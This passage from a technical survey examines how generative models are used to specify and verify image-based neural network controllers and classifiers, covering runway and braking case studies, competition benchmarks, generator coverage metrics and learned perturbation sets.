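A year earlier, researchers at HRL Laboratories built the easiest kind of generator in *Generate and Verify*. They collected 10,000 images of a road from AirSim, a driving simulator, and reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels in pure black and white. They then trained a decoder with two inputs, the vehicle's distance to a lane marker and its yaw angle. The decoder has no latent variables, so it produces exactly one image for each distance and angle. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property to verify is that this estimate is within 0.25 meters of the true distance.

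They split the positions into 400 cells and got a proof for 218 of them (55%), a counterexample in 56 (14%) and no answer in the other 126 (32%). The run took about 208 hours, with up to five cells processed in parallel. Each counterexample includes a position as well as an image, so an engineer can see where to collect more data. The failures clustered close to the marker at negative yaw angles and about 3 meters from it at positive ones.

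The decoded images had an average structural similarity of 0.823 with the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The HRL group did not use recall.

In a second experiment, the HRL group covered part of the lane marker in about half of the training images to imitate worn paint. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder with one latent number to represent the width of the gap. At first this number also carried information about the vehicle's position, so they had to shrink the encoder. The verifier proved 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. The proofs cover latent values between −0.1 and 0.1, which is about 8% of the latent values if they follow the usual standard normal distribution. The required accuracy was also low. The tolerance was 0.5 meters, and if the published range of distances is right, they ran only from 0.75 to 1 meter, so a network that always returned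 0.9 would pass.

### Tighter proofs over the same images

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, kept the runway generator and controller and worked on the two sources of outward rounding in the proof.

One is that the original method doesn't keep track of which steering angle belongs to which state. Suppose an aircraft is on the centerline with a heading error between 0 and 10 degrees, and the estimates are perfect. The steering angle then lies between −4.4 and 0 degrees, and over one second the heading changes by roughly the steering angle. The method combines the largest heading with the largest steering angle, and the smallest with the smallest, which gives new headings from −4.4 to 10 degrees. But the largest heading always comes with the strongest correction, so the new headings actually run only from 0 to 5.6 degrees.

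The other source is rounding to whole cells after every step. Each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced, so the excess compounds.

Cai and colleagues removed much of the first error by analyzing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together as one function. They first added the motion as an extra layer and ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the result. This failed because the verifier's early, loose bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, the angle at which the tangent is infinite. They then used an exact method that keeps track of which outputs belong to which inputs, and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation that has a proven error limit.

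To reduce the second error, they unrolled the loop, chaining two copies of the whole loop into one larger network so that rounding happens less often. Each additional copy adds two latent numbers. The table gives the results on the runway.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Seconds until the set stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 55 | 661 | 22 |
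| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 26 |

The final set shrinks from 4.0% of the grid to 1.5%. In this rerun the original method took 22 seconds to settle, where Katz and colleagues had reported 16, and Cai and colleagues give no reason for the difference. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the original method and one-step composition could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the two-step version could. The two-step analysis took about 3,955 hours of machine time, compared with 51 for one step.

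Cai and colleagues also verified a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The state is the car's distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells. A conditional GAN produces 32-by-32-pixel images from the distance and four latent numbers, and the controller uses a convolutional network. At 20 images per second, simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 others safe and left 3,868 undecided. When they slowed the controller to 5 images per second, it braked slightly worse, with 4.4% more cells leading to a crash in simulation. But the undecided share fell from 38.7% of the grid to 3.5%, because the car moves further between images and the rounding matters less. The share of undecided cells therefore mostly reflects the verification method and is a poor way to rank controllers.

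These improvements shrink the set of reachable states without adding any images to the proof. In the braking case, the GAN's latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw has all its values in that range about four times in a billion. Unless tiny latent changes alter the generated image sharply, the proof covers close to a single view of the stopped car at each distance. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the problems that still need better scaling.

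### An autoencoder and an assumption about reconstructions

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the GAN with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder can map real images into latent space. Their method, SEVIN, goes back to checking the controller on single images rather than in a closed loop.

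They recorded camera images and steering commands on a custom single-lane track in CARLA, another driving simulator. They reduced the images to 80 by 64 gray pixels and trained an autoencoder with 8 latent dimensions. Then they grouped the latent vectors by steering command, such as right turns, and took the convex hull of each group, leaving out vectors more than two standard deviations from its center. The verifier has to show that the controller steers right on every image decoded from the right-turn hull. Other properties require the steering value to stay within a band such as 0.1 to 0.4.

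Two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, satisfied all five properties on clean images, with each verified in under a second. Parameshwaran and Wang then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added motion blur. NvidiaNet failed 3 of 20 checks and ResNet18 failed 2 of 30, all at the strongest brightness change. Because each level of alteration has its own autoencoder, a failure at a stronger level may come from the new decoder as much as from the controller.

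To connect the proofs to the original images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller's output F changes by at most some ε when the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ replaces the image x:

‖F(x̂) − F(x)‖ ≤ ε.

This kind of assumption is useful because it compares outputs directly, so it needs no Lipschitz constant. If the verifier shows that all outputs over a hull lie between a and b, and the encoder maps x into that hull, then F(x) lies between a − ε and b + ε. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for an ε of about 1% of the output and call it measurable, but they report no measurement. Even a small ε would matter for the right-turn property, whose limit is exactly zero, because the proof would then allow a slight left turn on a real image of a gentle right-hand bend.

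A point in a hull between two right-turn vectors need not decode to a right turn, and the argument that it does relies only on the decoder being continuous. The formal definition also groups images by the controller's own output, so a proof shows that the controller behaves between the sampled points much as it does at them. A controller that consistently steers the wrong way could therefore pass.

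### The competition benchmark

Cai and Bak, with Ali Arjomandbigdeli, also proposed the competition benchmark in which a GAN's discriminator has to recover the distance given to its generator. It appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the benchmark now has 21 instances on 8 networks, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The distance and four latent numbers vary only within small ranges, and the discriminator's estimate of the distance must stay within a slightly larger range around the same center.

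The discriminator also outputs a score for whether the image is real or fake, but the property does not use this score. An instance can therefore hold for images that the discriminator would score as fake. The two networks learned from the same pictures, so the verification would probably never cover a kind of vehicle absent from the training data.

Not every solved instance comes with a proof. SobolBox, one of the tools entered in this benchmark in 2026, searches for violations by sampling and optimization, and its developer describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

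Both editions also include the runway network. The verifier has to show that the network's output stays within a band around a linear function of the state and the latent numbers, which still range from −0.8 to 0.8. The benchmark therefore tests how fast verifiers run on the same 200-meter stretch of simulated runway, and faster verifiers will not extend that stretch.

### Putting a probability on the gap

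Even without a proof that the generator covers the camera's images, one can estimate how often the difference between generated and real images matters. Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one with a stated probability, without assuming the shape of the distribution. NNV, a verifier in the 2025 competition, already includes a method based on conformal prediction that scales to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. That method bounds a network's outputs over a given set of inputs, so applying it to a joined generator and controller would not address the gap between generated and real images.

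To bound the gap itself, we could compare steering angles on real images with the verified intervals:

1. Collect n new camera images with known states, none of them used in training.
2. Run the controller on each and measure how far its steering angle falls outside the interval that the verifier found for that state's cell. Call this the overshoot. It is zero if the angle lies inside.
3. Sort the overshoots and let q be the largest.

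If the next image comes from the same source as the first n, so that every ordering of the n + 1 images is equally likely, its overshoot is the largest with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 images, the next overshoot is therefore at most q, the largest so far, with probability at least 99.9%. We would widen every steering interval by q on both sides and repeat the reachability analysis. If the analysis still shows that the aircraft stays on the runway, the aircraft can leave it only when some image's overshoot exceeds q. Ranking the differences between F(x̂) and F(x) in the same way would replace SEVIN's assumption with a measured value that is exceeded with a known probability.

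The limits on each image's failure probability add up over a run. With 999 calibration images, the limit is 0.1% per image, so at one image per second, the 40 seconds on the 200-meter stretch have a failure chance of at most 40 × 0.1% = 4%. Getting that down to 1% takes at least 3,999 calibration images. At 20 images per second, as in the braking system, a 40-second run has 800 images, and 999 calibration images would give a limit of 80%, which is too high to be useful.

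The assumption of a common source is also hard to meet. Katz and colleagues drew their states uniformly, but a taxiing aircraft spends most of its time near the center, and each image depends on the previous command. We could avoid this by treating a whole run as one observation and recording its largest overshoot. After 99 runs, the next run would have at least a 99% chance of staying within the largest overshoot recorded. But the same ranking argument works without a verifier. If the aircraft stayed on the runway in all 99 runs, the chance that it leaves in the next is at most 1%. Verification would add information about starting positions that were rare in the runs only if the overshoots there are no larger, which we can't check from the 99 runs. Either way, the probability applies only to the source of the calibration images, so overshoots measured in X-Plane would give no limit for the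 camera on a real wing.

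## Measuring which real images a generator leaves out

Katz and colleagues could use a verifier to search for the nearest generated image because their images had 128 pixels and their generator was small. Generators of detailed photographs are far too large for that. Researchers have instead estimated what these models leave out by sampling from them or by trying to reconstruct real photographs. They mostly wanted to compare generators, so their estimates need some interpretation before they can be applied to a certificate.

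### Duplicates in a random sample

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang estimated how many different images a GAN produces from how soon it repeats itself. The test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Suppose a generator produces N different images, all equally often. A sample of s images contains about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The chance of at least one duplicate is then about

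1 − exp(−s²/2N),

which reaches one half when s is about 1.18√N. So if half of all samples of size s contain a duplicate, N is about 0.7s², or roughly s².

Exact duplicates are too rare to rely on because the latent vector varies continuously. Arora and Zhang therefore used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, then checked those pairs for near-duplicates by eye. The program can miss duplicates, so the result is an upper estimate of the generator's variety.

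A sample of about 400 faces from a DCGAN trained on the CelebA portraits had an even chance of containing a duplicate. Squaring the sample size suggests that the model could effectively produce at most 160,000 different faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in its training set. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs. A GAN trained together with an encoder needed about 1,000 faces, which suggests up to a million different ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best GAN of the time produced a duplicate after 500 airplanes but after only 50 cars. This suggests that it could produce about 2,500 different cars, compared with the 6,000 in CIFAR-10.

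The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If one image comes up 10% of the time, a sample of 20 contains it at least twice with probability 61%, even if the other 90% of the output never repeats. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that the generator's range is small. Arora and Zhang argue that such uneven output would itself be a training failure, but the size of the range still matters for a certificate, because a proof over a region of latent space must hold for rare images as well as common ones. A low estimate does limit what a probabilistic guarantee shows. If a classifier is right on 95% of random latent vectors, and most of those vectors give one of 160,000 faces, the 95% mostly describes accuracy on those faces.

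A high estimate wouldn't show good coverage either, since a generator can produce a million different faces without producing any that wear glasses. The test also failed on variational autoencoders, which several of the certificates above use, because their faces were too blurry for a person to tell whether two were the same.

### Objects that disappear from the scene

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, by David Bau and colleagues, measures which objects a generator leaves out. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs, and compared the area each class covers. A Progressive GAN trained on pictures of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. Rarity alone can't explain this, because fountains are rarer than people in the church photographs, yet the GAN underrepresented them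 less.

They also combined the differences into a single distance, which adds the squared gaps in average area to a term for differences in how the areas vary together. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs were 5.57 apart. The distance from real bedrooms was 428.4 for an older GAN, 85.2 for a Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN got the beds and curtains about right but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

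An object can be scarce in samples and still be somewhere in the range. Bau and colleagues therefore took photographs that contain the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Gradient descent on z works for small generators but failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN, even for images that the GAN itself had produced. So they solved an easier problem:

1. Split the generator into early layers and late layers, so that g(z) = G_f(r), where r is the output of the early layers.
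2. Search over r instead of z. Every image that the whole generator can make can also be made by the late layers from some r, so the range of g lies inside the range of G_f.
3. If no r reproduces the photograph, no z does either.

The argument runs in one direction only. A good reconstruction from some r doesn't show that any z produces that r.

The search recovered generated images with an accuracy above 99%, so Bau and colleagues attribute its failures on photographs to the generator. This is strong evidence but not proof. The search starts from an encoder's guess and is penalized for moving away from it, and photographs outside the generator's range may be harder to search for than the generated images used to test it. Katz and colleagues' verifier does not have this weakness.

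The generators omitted objects entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. Large human figures vanished, leaving a plausible church with nobody in front of it. When the team gave the bedroom GAN a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, the reconstruction resembled a bed.

This is about the worst kind of gap for a certificate on, say, a pedestrian detector. The reconstruction looks like a good photograph, so a person checking samples for realism would pass it. A proof at that point shows how the detector behaves on the empty street, where the correct answer is "no pedestrian". Applying that result to the original photograph, which contains a pedestrian, would certify the wrong answer.

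### Nearest neighbors in feature space

Segmentation works for scenes made of nameable objects. A more general approach compares sets of images directly, and the usual version comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They feed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and represent each image by the activations of one of its last layers, a list of 4,096 numbers. Around each image they draw a ball that reaches to its third-nearest neighbor in its own set. Then

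precision = share of generated images inside the ball of at least one real image,

recall = share of real images inside the ball of at least one generated image.

Precision measures realism, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers. The recall that Katz and colleagues computed for the runway used pixel distances instead. BigGAN's recall on the ImageNet classes "lemon" and "broccoli" was very low, although both classes had quite good scores on the Fréchet Inception Distance, the most popular single-number measure. That measure compares only the average and spread of the features, and lemons vary little, so a generator can miss much of their variety and still score well.

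Recall can be high even when a generator leaves out almost every real image. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a model that outputs only the two training images that lie farthest apart. Each is the other's nearest neighbor, so the ball around each has a radius equal to the largest distance in the training set and contains every training image. Precision is 1 and recall is almost certainly 1.

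Less extreme versions occur in practice. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, added the strangest-looking StyleGAN images to a sample, one for every ten ordinary ones. Recall rose by more than 11% on CelebA and 15% on bedrooms, because outliers are far from their neighbors and so have large balls. Recall also failed to detect a shift in the mix of digits toward zeros until zeros made up over 90% of the sample. When the two sets came from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, recall was only 0.67.

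Their replacement draws the balls around the real images instead:

nearest-neighbor coverage = share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

Naeem and colleagues call this "coverage", but the longer name distinguishes it from the share of real images within a stated distance of the range. They also replace precision with density. To compute it, they count the real images whose balls contain each generated image, average the counts over all generated images, and divide by k, the number of neighbors that sets each ball's radius. Density measures how realistic the generated images are, so it does not show which real images the generator leaves out.

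A generator that matches the real distribution perfectly has an expected nearest-neighbor coverage of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5, when the real and generated sets are large and of equal size. Each of the k images closest to a real one is then equally likely to be real or generated, so all k are real with probability 1/2ᵏ. The ball around the real image contains no generated image only in that case. In the test with identical normal distributions, coverage was 0.97.

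Naeem and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits and then kept only latent vectors of length at most 1. Nearest-neighbor coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291, a loss of almost 30% of the covered digits. Density hardly changed (0.208 to 0.205), so the remaining images were no more realistic. A certificate over that ball would be easier to prove but would leave out the same variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw the same loss of variety in StyleGAN when they pulled latent vectors toward their average, although there the images became more realistic. Recall reached zero when all the vectors were identical.

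### What a classifier can tell apart in 2026

Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review written for physicists, report that the leading image generators are no longer GANs and variational autoencoders but diffusion models and their relatives, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. They also warn that a generative model has no built-in way to detect what it is missing. Researchers still use the 2019 definitions of precision and recall to evaluate diffusion models, as in *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies them to measurements of gene activity.

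A diffusion model's noise can have as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so the argument that the model's range has zero volume may not apply. But developers often run diffusion on a compressed version of the image and use an autoencoder's decoder to produce the pixels, so every output again comes from a decoder with a small input.

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (2026), Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk compared four current generators with real photographs. They took all 10,400 images from eight ImageNet categories, four of big cats and four of bears, and used a vision-language model to caption each photograph. With these captions as prompts, FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set. HunyuanImage 3.0 took so much compute that the team stopped at 1,000 images, bringing the total to 32,200 generated images.

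They then trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones, using a large pretrained vision network that had not seen ImageNet. Its accuracy was almost perfect, although many of the generated images look photorealistic to people. This result can suggest, but not prove, that the generator assigns probability zero to the set of real images. A classifier would prove it by making no errors on anything the world or the generator produces, not just on a test set.

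The result supports Arjovsky and Bottou's account, in which almost no photograph is exactly a generated image, but it doesn't show how far photographs are from generated images. The classifier might rely on differences as slight as traces of image compression, so the two sets could be very close together. The test also compares each photograph only with the image generated from its caption, and a different prompt or noise vector might have produced a closer one. Separability therefore doesn't measure the representation error δ or the share of photographs near the generator's range.

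The same team also trained a classifier to fail on real images by giving it generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. But it shows that high accuracy on these generators' images puts no limit on the error on photographs, and neither does a proof that covers only generated images.

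Ordinary networks did much better. The team trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images alone and tested them on both generated and real images. For each generator, the errors on real and generated images rose together, and for Qwen-Image the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real ones. This helps in choosing between networks, but a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose on real images. It would be perfect even if every network made exactly three times as many errors on real images as on generated ones.

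A smaller experiment with points in the plane suggests why the loss is hard to predict, since shifts of the same size reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The team started with identical real and generated distributions and slid the generated one away. When it moved across the boundary between the classes, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real points jumped almost to chance. At a shift of about 0.225, some training runs still reached the best possible accuracy, while others did no better than chance. When the generated distribution moved along the boundary, the typical network remained much more accurate than chance even after the two distributions no longer overlapped.

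### Feature distance and pixel distance

The transfer inequality needs the pixel distance between a real image and a generated one, but precision, recall and nearest-neighbor coverage use distances between features. Write φ for the feature network and K for its Lipschitz constant. Then

‖φ(x) − φ(g(z))‖ ≤ K·‖x − g(z)‖.

So two images with distant features must also be far apart in pixels, by at least the feature distance divided by K, but two images with close features can be any distance apart in pixels. A real image with no generated image near it in feature space is therefore a gap in what the generator produces, but a real image that counts as covered may still be far outside the certified region.

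The metrics have this property by design. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried features from earlier layers and found that the late ones worked considerably better, presumably because they put less weight on the exact position of things. Naeem and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large pixel distance even though a person sees no difference. In a 64 by 64 grayscale image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes over by one pixel switches all 4,096 pixels between black and white. The resulting distance is 64, the largest possible.

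*Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) comes closer to what a certificate requires because it measures how well a GAN can reconstruct each of 50,000 training images. An ordinary GAN reconstructed most of them poorly throughout training. But the reported error is LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal activations, so the same problem remains.

The choice of feature network also changes the result. Naeem and colleagues measured nearest-neighbor coverage for a GAN's recordings of spoken digits, represented as spectrograms. Coverage was 0.020 with features from a VGG-16 trained on photographs and 0.653 for the same recordings with features from an untrained VGG-16.

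If the classifier itself works on the features, and its margin is a function of φ(x) with Lipschitz constant L′, then the transfer inequality holds with L′ in place of L and feature distance in place of pixel distance. The user would still have to replace the nearest-neighbor radius, which depends on how crowded the real images are, with the margin divided by L′. A recall of 0.9 at the nearest-neighbor radius doesn't show how many images pass at the new radius.

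### Averages and the worst image

Every score above is a share or an average over real images, but a certificate meant to cover all of them depends on the one the generator reproduces worst. An average representation error of 0.1 could mean that 1% of the images are 10 units away and the rest are reproduced perfectly.

Larger samples help, but they cannot rule out uncovered images. If the pixel distances for 50,000 randomly chosen real images all fall within the certified radius, then with 95% confidence, the share of images beyond the radius is below 3/50,000, or 0.006%. A camera that takes 20 images per second records 72,000 an hour, so this limit still allows about four uncovered images per hour. These may well be consecutive, since whatever made one image unusual is probably still in view in the next.

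Scoring each kind of image separately makes such gaps easier to see, as in the BigGAN results for lemons and broccoli. But someone has to name the kinds in advance, and even the segmentation network in Bau and colleagues' test could detect only objects on its list of 336.

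## Learning a set of perturbations from paired real images

A generator that only has to alter a photograph has an easier job than one that has to produce the whole picture. Wong and Kolter build such generators from pairs (x, x̃), where x is an image and x̃ is a perturbed version of it, such as the same room under a different lamp. The generator receives x along with a latent vector z, so z has to describe only the change. Its outputs for one image make up the perturbation set

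S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where ε is the radius of a ball in latent space. A certificate then covers every image in S(x), with x fixed and z anywhere in the ball.

The method learns the change from pairs of images that show it, without needing an equation. In the face experiments, the decoder had to rebuild a portrait from 32 or 64 numbers. Here it can take the details from x, which avoids much of the loss of detail. Wong and Kolter say this also avoids the blur typical of variational autoencoders.

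### What the set has to contain

A ball in pixel space contains every image within its radius by definition, but a learned set may miss the changes it should describe. Wong and Kolter therefore define two properties that relate the set to pairs of real images.

The necessary subset property holds for a pair (x, x̃) with approximation error δ if some image in S(x) lies within δ of x̃, under a distance d such as the mean squared difference between pixel values. To test it, one solves

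min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of d(g(z, x), x̃).

This is the representation error of x̃ again, restricted to images that the generator makes from x with latent vectors in the ball.

The sufficient likelihood property treats g(z, x) as the center of a normal distribution over images, where z is drawn at random from the ball. The property holds if the density at x̃, averaged over z, is above a stated level. A set can contain a close match for x̃ and still fail this test, because random draws may almost never land near the match. This doesn't affect a proof that covers the whole set, but it matters when someone trains a classifier on random samples from the set, or when a guarantee covers only a share of the latent vectors.

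### From training loss to approximation error

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder takes both x and x̃ and returns a normal distribution over z.
- The prior network takes x alone and returns another normal distribution over z, with mean μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x).
- The decoder g takes z and x and returns an image.

Training rewards the decoder for recovering x̃ from the encoder's z and penalizes the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. Because of this penalty, x alone is enough to locate the latent vectors of its likely perturbations. The ball in S(x) is centered at the prior network's mean μ(x) and scaled by its standard deviation σ(x), so z = μ(x) + u·σ(x) with ‖u‖ ≤ ε.

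Their Theorem 1 connects the training loss to the necessary subset property. It assumes that, for the pair in question, the average of log p(x̃ | z, x) over the encoder's z is at least R, and that the KL divergence in latent dimension i is at most Kᵢ/2. Let m be the number of pixel values and k the number of latent dimensions. Choose α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard normal distribution. Then there is a z with

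‖(z − μ(x))/σ(x)‖ ≤ ε, where ε = B·r + √(ΣKᵢ), and

‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ δ, where δ = −(2R + m·log 2π)/(1 − α).

The constant B limits how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior network's. It depends only on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach 0.

The formula for δ becomes much simpler if we write out the likelihood. The decoder's distribution is a normal with variance 1 around g(z, x), so

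log p(x̃ | z, x) = −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² − ½m·log 2π.

Let E be the expected squared reconstruction error, which is the average of ‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² over the encoder's z. If R is exactly the average log-likelihood, then 2R = −E − m·log 2π. The terms with m cancel, leaving

δ = E/(1 − α).

With E = 1, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces δ from 1.11 to 1.01. With two latent dimensions, it also increases the ball's radius, r = √(−2 ln α), from 2.15 to 3.03. A smaller α therefore gives a closer match but a larger set to verify.

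The proof has three steps:

1. Take the ball of radius r around the encoder's mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations. It holds a share 1 − α of the encoder's draws.
2. Suppose the squared error exceeded E/(1 − α) everywhere in this ball. The ball alone would then contribute more than E to the average, which is impossible. So some z in the ball has an error of at most E/(1 − α).
3. Convert the distance of that z to the prior network's units. The conversion stretches the ball by at most B, and the two means lie at most √(ΣKᵢ) apart. Adding these gives ε.

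The theorem justifies the training method, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the ball that Wong and Kolter use. Their model of image corruptions has about 500 latent numbers and an average KL divergence of 69.3 on test pairs. Even if each latent number accounts for an equal part of the divergence, which gives the smallest B, the formula with α = 0.1 requires ε to be about 44. They set ε to 28, the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean on a held-out set of pairs. This is a reasonable way to choose a radius.

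The theorem's assumptions also concern one pair at a time, but training controls only an average over pairs. Checking R and the Kᵢ for a particular pair requires x̃, and a user who has x̃ can more simply search S(x) for the image closest to it. For a photograph not yet taken, the user can only hope that it resembles the collected pairs.

### The measured errors in pixels

Wong and Kolter trained models on three kinds of change. The errors below are averages over test pairs.

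| Images | Change | Radius ε | Squared error per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Rotation, scaling and shifting | 14 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 12 corruptions, including blur, snow and JPEG compression | 28 | 0.005 |
| Indoor scenes | Lighting | 17 | 0.006 |

Theorem 1 bounds the sum of squared errors over all pixel values, but the table gives the average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an average of 0.005 corresponds to a sum of about 15.4 and a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.07 per value, or 18 of 255 brightness steps. The lighting images have 70,125 values, which gives a distance of about 20.5. To extend a proof over these distances using the transfer inequality, a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 would need a margin of 3.9 on the CIFAR-10 images and 20.5 on the lighting images.

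The MNIST figure probably uses a different brightness scale. Wong and Kolter also trained a model of random pixel noise no larger than 0.3, and its error was at least 0.25. On a scale from 0 to 1, returning the clean digit would give an error of at most 0.09.

For each pair, they searched for the nearest generated image by gradient descent from the encoder's guess, so the true smallest distance may be less than the one in the table. This may have happened with the corruption model, where decoding a random draw from the encoder's distribution gives an error of only 0.0006. Either the better latent vectors lie outside the ball of radius 28, or the search misses them.

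The set also contains images very different from x̃. When Wong and Kolter searched the corruption model's ball for the image farthest from x̃, the squared error averaged 0.17. They don't consider this distance a defect, since a set of rotated digits has to contain digits far from any particular rotation. But training doesn't limit the maximum distance. They give the example of an error function with a spike of height a and a half-width of 1/a². As a grows, the average error under a normal distribution shrinks toward zero while the largest error grows without limit. Such a spike in S(x) would make a proof harder to obtain. In the lighting model, attacks that used the full radius of 17 produced dark shadows that hid objects. A certificate at that radius may require the classifier to recognize objects that a person can't see.

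There is also indirect evidence that the corruption set resembles the corruptions. A classifier trained on random samples from the set got 90.5% of corrupted test pictures right, compared with 87.7% for one trained on the corrupted pictures themselves.

### Certified accuracy under corruption and lighting

To certify a classifier on S(x), Wong and Kolter apply randomized smoothing to the latent vector. They decode many noisy copies of it with the same x, classify each decoded image, and take the majority vote. With 10,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is at most 3.2 times the noise level σ, which requires a unanimous vote.

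They report results at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the latent vectors of 25%, 50% and 75% of corrupted images. No image passed at a radius of 10.2.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on clean pictures | On the 12 corruptions | On 3 held-out corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
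| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% |

The 86.7% in the last row looks like a mistake because it equals the clean accuracy. With σ = 3.19, a radius of 2.7 requires a winning vote share of about 80%, and a radius of 3.9 requires about 89%. If the 86.7% is right, every correctly classified image had a vote share of at least 80%, but more than half of them were below 89%.

Latent distance in this model sorts the corruptions by type, so the 39.4% at the median radius doesn't apply to half of every kind. A radius of 5 includes all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but leaves out the snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion. Snow and fog are the changes that are hardest to write down as equations. Because of this split, Wong and Kolter describe the result as a guarantee against corruptions such as defocus blur and JPEG compression.

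The lighting experiment is the only one of the three in which both images of a pair are photographs. It uses about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and the classifier labels the material at every pixel. With σ = 6.90, it labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly on test scenes. At a radius of 7.35, which contains half of the lighting changes, 12.4% of pixels were provably correct.

Smoothing through a learned decoder may also lose a useful property of pixel smoothing, where a certificate for the original picture applies to the perturbed one. This holds for pixels because adding noise n to a picture already perturbed by u is the same as adding u + n to the original. With a decoder g, the certificate for a clean photograph x concerns votes over g(u + n, x). On a foggy day the camera supplies x̃, so the procedure votes over g(n, x̃), which perturbs a picture that already has fog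 in it. The proof doesn't connect these two votes, even if x̃ equals g(u, x) exactly. The guarantee would apply if the system also had x, but then it could classify x instead.

At the highest noise level, accuracy on the held-out corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) was almost 20 points lower than on the 12 corruptions in the training pairs. This test measures accuracy, not distance from S(x), so it doesn't show whether S(x) contains an image close to a spattered one.

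### The generator as a specification

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of autoencoder but certify the ordinary classifier, without a vote. They aim to prove that the classifier labels every image in S(x) correctly. If a foggy photograph is exactly in S(x), the proof applies to it. The method is also deterministic, whereas smoothing leaves a small chance of a false certificate.

Their generators have 8 latent numbers and end in one sigmoid for each pixel value, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Verifiers usually enclose a sigmoid between two straight lines. A proof can then fail only because the lines allow outputs that the sigmoid never gives, and a verifier that draws the lines once has no way to make progress after that. Wu and colleagues tighten the lines only where a failed proof shows that they are too loose:

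1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines and pass the problem to Marabou, a verifier that handles the ReLUs exactly. If the property holds for this looser problem, it holds for the real network.
2. If it doesn't hold, Marabou returns a counterexample, which assigns an input p and an output q to each sigmoid. If every q is the sigmoid's true value at p, the counterexample is real and the classifier has failed.
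3. Where q is wrong, add a new bound made of two line segments that meet at the true value. The bound excludes the false point but keeps the whole sigmoid curve.
4. Run Marabou again. The method adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

For example, a sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.982 as its input goes from 0 to 4, and the straight line between these ends is a valid lower bound. At an input of 2, the line is at 0.741 and the sigmoid is at 0.881. Suppose the counterexample has an output of 0.75 there, which the line allows. The new lower bound goes from 0.5 to 0.881 and then to 0.982, which rules out 0.75.

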